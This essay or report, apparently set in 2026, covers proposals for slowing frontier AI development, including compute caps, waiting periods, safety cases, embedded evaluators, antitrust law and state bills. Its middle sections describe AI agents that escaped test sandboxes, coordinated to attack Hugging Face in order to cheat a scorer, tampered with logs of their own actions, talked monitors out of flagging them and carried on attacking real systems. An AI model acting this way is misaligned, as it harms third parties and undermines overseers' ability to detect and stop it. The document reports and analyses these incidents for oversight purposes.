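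*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model with superintelligence as the milestone. A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because holding up one AI model also delays its successors. It is still short because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of results agree well, but this isn't evidence that the model is right, since both come from it.

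The estimate for the six-week delay is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so the company loses little progress towards dangerous capabilities. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's plans to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. Lifland considered 14 days "non-negligible" and useful practice for a longer wait. The estimates support both reactions, since a few weeks is a real delay but far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants for safety research.

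The one-year estimate for the cap is the most important, but it is rough. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal. The illustrative calculation gives a similar gain of 13 months if the intelligence explosion is a year away at full speed and the exponent is 0.5, because 12 months become 25. With an exponent of 0.25, the gain falls to about five months.

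All these estimates also depend on when the limit starts. Lifland and colleagues report that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has a median forecast of about May 2027 for AI that can fully automate AI research. The Californian bill's limits would start in April at the earliest. If Kokotajlo is right, most of the progress a cap could have slowed will already have happened.

### Caps or blocked internal use

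Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would rather block companies from using certain models internally than move compute away from research. He mostly has in mind using risk assessments to decide which models to block. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) responds by comparing caps on research compute with fixed waiting periods and with a freeze, under which no model above a chosen capability level may do AI research. It concludes that caps are about as good as the alternatives or slightly better, and that a combination would be best if politics allowed it.

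A cap and a waiting period differ mainly in when they add the most time. Suppose that, at full speed, AI takes 12 months to go from helping researchers to replacing them, and then one month to become far more capable than any person. A cap that halves the speed of research would add 12 months to the first stage but only one to the second. A waiting period would add little to the first stage, because a model a few months old is almost as good as the newest one. It could add more than the cap in the second stage, when even a two-month-old model would be far behind.

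The second stage is probably more dangerous, which favours Hubinger's side. But a cap starts working immediately, even if AI contributes little to research. Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also supports caps. METR attributed about 80% of the company's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get more done with AI will also buy them more chips for experiments. Counting those extra chips separately brings AI's share below 50%. If that is right, keeping the newest model out of research would remove less of the acceleration than METR's figure suggests, and a cap would remove more.

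Lifland argues that blocking internal use would still require auditing every chip, because a company could otherwise run the blocked model on chips that the auditors cannot see. Auditors would also have to check that no outside customer was using the model for research on the company's behalf.

The AI Futures Project expects a cap to be easier to apply fairly than Hubinger's approach of blocking individual models. Compute shares can be measured, so a government that let one company exceed the limit would leave evidence of favouritism. Bias is harder to prove in a decision to block a model, because that decision rests on an assessor's opinion. But Hubinger's approach has the advantage of targeting the models that seem dangerous, while a cap slows careful and careless companies equally.

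elifland and romeo think a cap and a waiting period are close enough in value that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible. If both were feasible, the cap could slow research now, and the waiting period could take over as AI began to do more of the research.

### Time at the wrong stage

A full pause would slow research more than any of these limits. The AI Futures Project suggests a simple version in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers, though people could still look for better algorithms without running experiments.

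*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause is likely to come at the wrong time. Safety work may be most valuable during a fairly short "critical window", and nobody can predict exactly when it will open. If a pause comes too early, researchers can learn little from the models they have, as Amodei said of the 2023 proposal, and the pause stops them from learning when the window is likely to open.

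An early pause could cause companies to move through the dangerous stage of AI development faster than if they had never paused. If the world's stock of AI chips triples every year, companies that pause for six months would restart with 1.7 times as many chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favors limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more: a hard cap on research compute, a tax that rises as companies approach the cap, and a limit on the size of training runs in case companies evade the other two.

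Lifland disagrees and wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, mainly to gain time for an international agreement and to show China that it is serious. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected.

The objection to pausing early was also stronger when the critical window seemed many years away. If AI could automate AI research during 2027, a pause that winter would come only months before the window opened. Adjustable limits would suit the uncertain timing better, but someone would have to tighten them at the right moment, when each month of delay would cost the companies more than it does now.

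## What would it take to catch and stop an AI system that is going wrong?

A slower pace gives people more time to notice that an AI system is misbehaving, but they still have to notice it and then stop it. That takes a chain of six things:

1. The company decides in advance which behaviour will make it stop.
2. A person or a monitoring system detects that behaviour.
3. The news reaches someone who does not depend on the project's success.
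4. Someone has the authority to stop the system, and uses it.
5. The stop works on every copy.
6. Before work resumes, the company proves that it has fixed the fault.

If each link worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only 53% of the time. Repeated chances help, since a monitor that detects half of all problems would catch a given problem 88% of the time if it had three independent chances. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI missed all three chances it had to stop its agents before they attacked another company.

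### The attack on Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities.

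In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that roughly 1,200 of these agents found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of source code.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The agents already had a way to work out the expected answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. They attacked Hugging Face's servers in the hope of finding clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that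 the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did | Link that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages, and agents using the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July problems did not know how much this mattered | Reporting |
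| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | On-call staff traced it to a test and advised that the test could continue | Agreed line, use of authority |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July | Proof of repair |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it had not noticed | Detection |
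| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | It stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | None, but too late |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives | It found one more version still running on 29 July | A complete stop |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were the intruders.

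The agents were taking a hacking test, so on 27 June the on-call staff probably thought the test explained the suspicious activity and saw no problem. Their decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. If a rule had ended the test whenever an agent was found outside its test area, the staff would not have had to make that judgement.

The repair in early July was also too narrow. OpenAI closed the weakness the agents had used, but they were just as inclined to look for another and found one within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour.

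Links can also fail together, so the 53% figure is too simple. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, while inside the company's own systems, read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent that could switch off the monitoring would defeat detection and everything that depends on it.

The models were still running on OpenAI's chips, so the company could shut them down once it understood what was happening. It might not be able to shut down a system that had copied itself elsewhere. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot". Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) agreed and added that it might be the last one people get. Agents may become better at hiding what they do. At least a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues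 studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% managed it in small trials. The tampering was meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but the same skill would work on both.

### Anthropic's incidents

In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In August it found a fourth case, from January, among records that the first search had missed.

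These incidents were milder. Each run involved a single agent, which did not hide its actions. The models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet, because a partner company's test machines had a connection that neither company knew about. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

The models reacted differently when they found evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the library's security removed it. A research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

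Detection was the weakest step here too. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and two of the affected organisations knew nothing until Anthropic told them. But Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its staff first saw signs of a problem. That decision was easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced in June, because Anthropic was reading records of finished tests and knew what had just happened to OpenAI.

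Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. By September, AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

### Faster alarms

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. The monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, at any hour if it is serious. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it.

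OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Even a later alarm might have limited the damage, because the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from Hugging Face's first leaked secrets to running their own commands on its servers. More capable agents could be much faster. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

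False alarms are the main drawback of monitoring. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a second scan, by Claude, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If a live monitor interrupted work as often as the first scan flagged records, researchers would soon want it switched off. To reduce false alarms, a company can make its monitor less sensitive and miss more real problems, or pay for a second check on everything the monitor flags.

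A clever model may also persuade a monitor not to flag it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents and found that one type would have missed the worst of them, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced the monitor that the model was in a simulation. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, and METR reported in October that they had found several new ways to get past it.

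These are reasons to have several safeguards that fail in different ways. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger barriers around tests and stricter controls on training among Anthropic's changes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, and drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must report, with a set response to each. This would provide the agreed threshold that was missing in June, if OpenAI doesn't change it when it becomes inconvenient.

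### Making a safety case

An alarm helps only after something has gone wrong. Some pacing proposals would require a safety case, which is a structured argument that has to persuade a sceptic beforehand that a system is safe. Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit one to a regulator.

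Suppose a company wants to test a new model's hacking skills. Its main claim might be that the test is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. A short version of the case could look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the internet | Engineers checked every connection, and other AI models tried to get out and failed | The new model may be better at escaping than the models that tried |
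| If it gets out, staff will know within 30 minutes | The monitor caught replays of past incidents | The model may behave in a new way or mislead the monitor |
| Staff will stop it before it does serious harm | They stopped every test in a series of surprise drills | A real attack may move faster than the drills |
| It would rarely attack a real system anyway | It seldom did so in simulations | It may have known that they were simulations |

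Writing the argument down shows what it depends on. Anthropic's tests relied on the machines having no internet connection, and a reviewer who asked for evidence of this would probably have found that nobody had checked properly. The table would also have shown OpenAI that its tests depended heavily on the barrier around them, because it was running the models without many of its other safeguards.

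Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that the people who prepared the safety case missed the danger because they had assumed the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a finished model and impatient customers would be tempted to make the same assumption.

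Anthropic argued in a 2025 risk report that its models at the time posed very little risk of sabotage. The report is probably the nearest thing to a reviewed safety case for a frontier model. METR saw internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees, and it agreed with the conclusion. The case was relatively easy to make because those models were not capable of much sabotage. A case for a more capable model can't rely on that inability, so it has to rest on how the model behaves. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz prefers requiring safety cases to the other pacing options he discusses, but he accepts that this is harder to put into practice.

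An AI system's behaviour is difficult to interpret, even with a complete record. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind about largely the same records. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 was interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and the company says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

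Safety results from one setting may not apply in another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a research test that used neither. A safety case for a product therefore provides little evidence that the model is safe during the months when the company trains and tests it.

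### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic's published results suggest that they do. The company simulated the Mythos 5 incident and measured how often several models took a severely harmful action. The table shows these results alongside Help Net Security's figures for Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests.

| Model | Harmful action in the rebuilt incident | Went outside the weakened sandbox |
|---|---|---|
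| Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 30% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | – | 3.1% |

Both columns show a large improvement on Mythos 5 within months, but they measure different things, so the 80% and 3% figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning behind that model's worst behaviour. Allowing time for safety research is meant to produce improvements like these.

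Using Mythos 5 as the baseline makes the improvement look larger, however, because Anthropic considers that model unusually bad on these tests. Mythos 5.2 did only slightly better than Opus 5.5. In the rebuilt incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. This makes it hard to tell whether such a model is dangerous or has just recognized the exercise. Mythos 5.2 suspects it is being tested so often that its results are hard to interpret for the same reason.

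Even a real rate of 3.1% would be high for a company that runs many agents. In a hundred independent runs like those in the weakened sandbox, the chance that at least one agent would go outside the sandbox is 96%. To bring that chance below 5%, the rate would have to fall about 60-fold, to about 0.05%. Ordinary work presumably offers fewer temptations than a test designed to provide them. But agents that can communicate are not independent. Of the 533 agents that were established on the message board when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined the attack.

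Anthropic's earlier tests also did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, because nobody had thought to test a model in an environment that was meant to be simulated but was accidentally real. The company has since added that situation to its tests, which helps with future models that encounter it but not with situations the company hasn't thought of.

### Evaluators inside the company

If the evidence is this open to interpretation, it matters who evaluates it. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess a company's training methods as well as its finished models, and cites banking as a precedent. In the United States, government examiners work full time at the largest banks, can inspect any of the banks' records and can order them to stop unsafe practices.

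The Hugging Face investigation shows that continuing access makes a large difference. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days and gave them about 285 records of agents' activity. They pointed out what was missing, returned twice, and eventually saw about 1,300 records, which led them to revise their report substantially. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

They still could not examine everything. OpenAI had locked away the research model, so they could not question it. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had responded. They had many records to read and little time, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

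The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the deeper access that METR thinks investigators need. For example, they should be able to search a model's training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of that data to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This would require much of the company's compute and access to some of its most closely guarded secrets.

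Anthropic has put more of such access in writing than OpenAI has. Its agreement with METR on the four incidents covers records from outside the periods when the incidents happened, and lets employees share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

But METR is there by invitation, so it cannot demand a document, publish what the company insists on redacting, or halt a training run. Anthropic dropped METR's check on its use of compute halfway through. Wijk and colleagues admit that while drafting and editing their report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions. Bank examiners have less reason to worry about this because banks cannot refuse to let them in.

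Regulators may have the legal power to intervene and still not use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had detected many of the problems and had the authority to act, but they did not force the bank to fix them soon enough. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would strengthen detection and independent reporting, but someone else would still have to stop the system.

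In September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a framework, verifiable by third parties, for pacing AI development (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They presented this as a stopgap because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

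Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the information they allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what they had shared.

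ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the different account that the researchers gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

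Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. OpenAI is also right to protect some secrets, including methods that would help its competitors move faster. Outsiders can't judge whether it acted fairly without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right, because an engineer who sees something alarming now knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but not what he did wrong. The safest course for that engineer is to say less. The researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, though nobody has published evidence of whether it has. OpenAI does not seem to have ended its relationship with METR, which published its findings about the company's monitoring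 two weeks later.

OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what employees may tell an evaluator, as Anthropic's agreement with METR does at least in part. It could also show its evidence to someone both sides trust, such as a retired judge, who could say, without revealing the secrets, whether the three had broken a clear rule.

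## Who could lawfully make AI companies slow down?

In September 2026, the sponsors of three state AI laws asked the leading developers to agree on a slower pace. Nine days later, the heads of four of those companies said they wanted a slower pace. But American law makes such an agreement between competitors risky.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to produce less is a classic example, because customers then pay more or get less. An agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly would limit quality rather than quantity, but customers would still get a worse product than under competition. Courts condemn the plainest restraints, such as price-fixing, without asking why the companies agreed to them. They judge others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against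 any benefit to competition.

Safety has no obvious place in that comparison. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price because cheap bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers if they defended a joint slowdown by pointing to the dangers of racing.

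### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs say the companies made an illegal deal, mostly on the day of the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the employees' July petition as an early sign of coordination. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

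The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask the government for regulation or even for an exemption. They object only to rivals agreeing with each other to slow down. The lawsuit may fail on that point, because praising an essay is very different from agreeing on a schedule. But a pact detailed enough to slow development would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case, and plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

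Amodei anticipated this problem and, in his essay, asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

The request met opposition in Washington. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (one of the two federal antitrust agencies), said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, though he was giving a personal opinion. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for an exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver in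 Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they think companies could still hold properly structured safety talks.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse for rules that keep competitors out. But many wanted guidance. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" saying whether it would challenge a planned agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission can give an advisory opinion. One expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that regulators could lawfully accept less competition in exchange for safety. Miller is more optimistic in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and argues that companies already have more room to cooperate than the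 debate over a waiver suggests.

That is probably true of sharing safety research or accident reports. It is less convincing for an agreement on pace, which directly restrains competition. A favorable letter from the Justice Department also wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. A legal requirement avoids this problem, because companies that each obey the same rule have not made an agreement.

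### What governments can already do

A government that wants to slow AI development needs some power over what companies do internally. If a rule only delays releases, a company can still use its newest model for research, and that research may not slow down.

No general law lets the American government stop a model. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues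 that companies now need permission in practice.

These 19 days show that the government can act quickly when it is frightened, in this case by what the models could do in cyberattacks. But export controls are a poor tool for pacing AI development, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners and contain no standard for how fast AI should improve. They can still disrupt work inside a company, since the law treats giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export. Outsiders also can't easily tell what standard officials are using. In early November, the government would not publish details of its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

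Voluntary testing also depends on the company's willingness to take part. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic decided in September not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Lawmakers gave up stronger safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent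 audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

SB 53 gives the state a limited way to slow developers, because it requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to stop at some threshold, breaking that promise is illegal. However, the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have prevented developers from loosening their promises as described earlier. The fine is also small for a large developer, at most $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for OpenAI.

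The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. But the Act mainly covers models that companies release in Europe, so an American company could keep a model out of Europe and use it at home to build the next one.

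| Existing power | Can it delay a release? | Can it stop internal use? | What must companies disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US early-access framework | Only if the company agrees to wait | No | The model itself, to officials, voluntarily |
| US export controls | Yes, as in June 2026 | Perhaps in part, through limits on foreign staff | Nothing in particular |
| California, SB 53 | No | No, though a company must keep to its own framework | Framework, incidents and internal risks |
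| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | Framework and incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | As above, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Not for purely internal research | Technical documents and serious incidents |

### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic supported all three state laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought disclosure was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground. He proposes that qualified outsiders test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release if the risks were unacceptable.

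Anthropic had been circulating a weaker bill in Congress, a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

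The principles Amodei published on 30 November go much further than either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that companies would have to assess a frontier model whenever they began training it or using it internally, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. An agency would also hold back models that reached a capability threshold before their safeguards were ready. Parekh thinks this comes close to a licence to train, since the agency could act even when no danger was imminent.

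That difference between the leaked bill and the November principles matters most for a slowdown. Pacing is supposed to leave time for safety work before a catastrophe is close, so a government that had to prove imminent danger could never use the power for pacing. The November principles also say federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed. If Anthropic means it, the rewritten bill should include the same provision.

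### A standards body, a building ban and a speed limit

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants something closer to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the AI industry would fund it, and it would begin with voluntary reviews before release. The reviews could later become a condition for selling a model. Such a body could probably start work sooner than a new agency and pay well enough to hire people who understand the models. But it would depend on money from the companies it judged, and Hassabis's plan covers market access rather than research inside a company.

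Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centres. The moratorium wouldn't regulate models, so companies could keep training better ones on the chips they already had. But it would be much easier to enforce than the other proposals because inspectors can easily see building sites.

The most direct attempt to legislate a slower pace is SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December. It would cap research compute and impose a waiting period for new models on developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year. According to Lifland and colleagues, the state's Office of Emergency Services could further limit the rate of progress from July 2027, or set a minimum share of compute for safety.

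| Proposal | Can it delay a release? | Can it stop internal use or training? | What must companies disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's five principles | Yes | Yes, including training runs | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
| Anthropic's leaked draft bill | Only after proving imminent catastrophe in court | No clear power to do so | Results of outside testing |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not at first, but later perhaps | No | Models, for review before release |
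| Sanders's moratorium | No | No, but it limits the supply of new compute | Nothing about models |
| California, SB 27 | Not directly | It limits research compute and bars new models from research for a time | Capabilities, staff surveys and use of compute |

SB 27 doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how much it would slow companies down. A 60% cap would barely affect a company that now spends 64% of its compute on research, while a 15% cap would change its whole business.

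The bill is also weak on verification. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* highlights the bill's monthly reports on compute, with independent verification. But Lifland and colleagues found that the verification would become compulsory only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, and that the regulator could not carry out its own audits in the meantime. For those 18 months, California would largely have to trust the companies' reports. The maximum daily fine for a violation would be $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that share blank too.

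SB 27's limits are supposed to begin on 1 April 2027. An ordinary California law passed that year would take effect the following January, so lawmakers would have to pass the bill as an urgent measure, with two-thirds of each house in favour. Companies would probably also sue, since much of the computing the bill would limit happens in other states.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill anyway. He says he would not have done so a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks the danger is close enough to take that chance. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Some OpenAI employees have publicly welcomed the bill, although one of them had doubts about capping a percentage of compute.

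California also has a milder option and a stricter one. AB 1, a companion bill, would add embedded evaluators and tougher enforcement to SB 53, and looks easier to pass. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as a temporary one on self-improving AI.

Congress could override state laws on the development of AI models. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would do so for three years. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, AI research would become fully automated during that time. Nobody has formally introduced the draft yet, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They may prefer a stricter federal law, but President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.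 According to Bloomberg, he said in November that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". California therefore looks like the most likely place for a binding limit in the next few months.

### Voters and data centres

Public opinion favours going slower. In a Gallup poll from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. That September, the Pew Research Center reported that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Both polls predate the attack on Hugging Face. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted by Newsweek, thinks trust in AI has since fallen, perhaps to its lowest level ever.

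On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centre construction, which is more concrete than telling a pollster that AI should slow down. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

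The results are lopsided, but they come from places where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so voters elsewhere are probably less hostile. The results also don't show why people voted as they did. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and people who live near data centres often complain of noise. People might object to a large factory for the same reasons, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still object to a noisy data centre nearby.

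In his June essay, months before the votes, Amodei offered another explanation for public hostility to data centres, calling it largely a symbol of wider economic worries about AI, such as losing a job. That would explain why opposition is so strong even where a company offers to pay for the extra electricity, as Anthropic has pledged to do. The theory is also convenient for Anthropic, which needs more data centres, because it makes complaints about water and noise sound less serious than they are.

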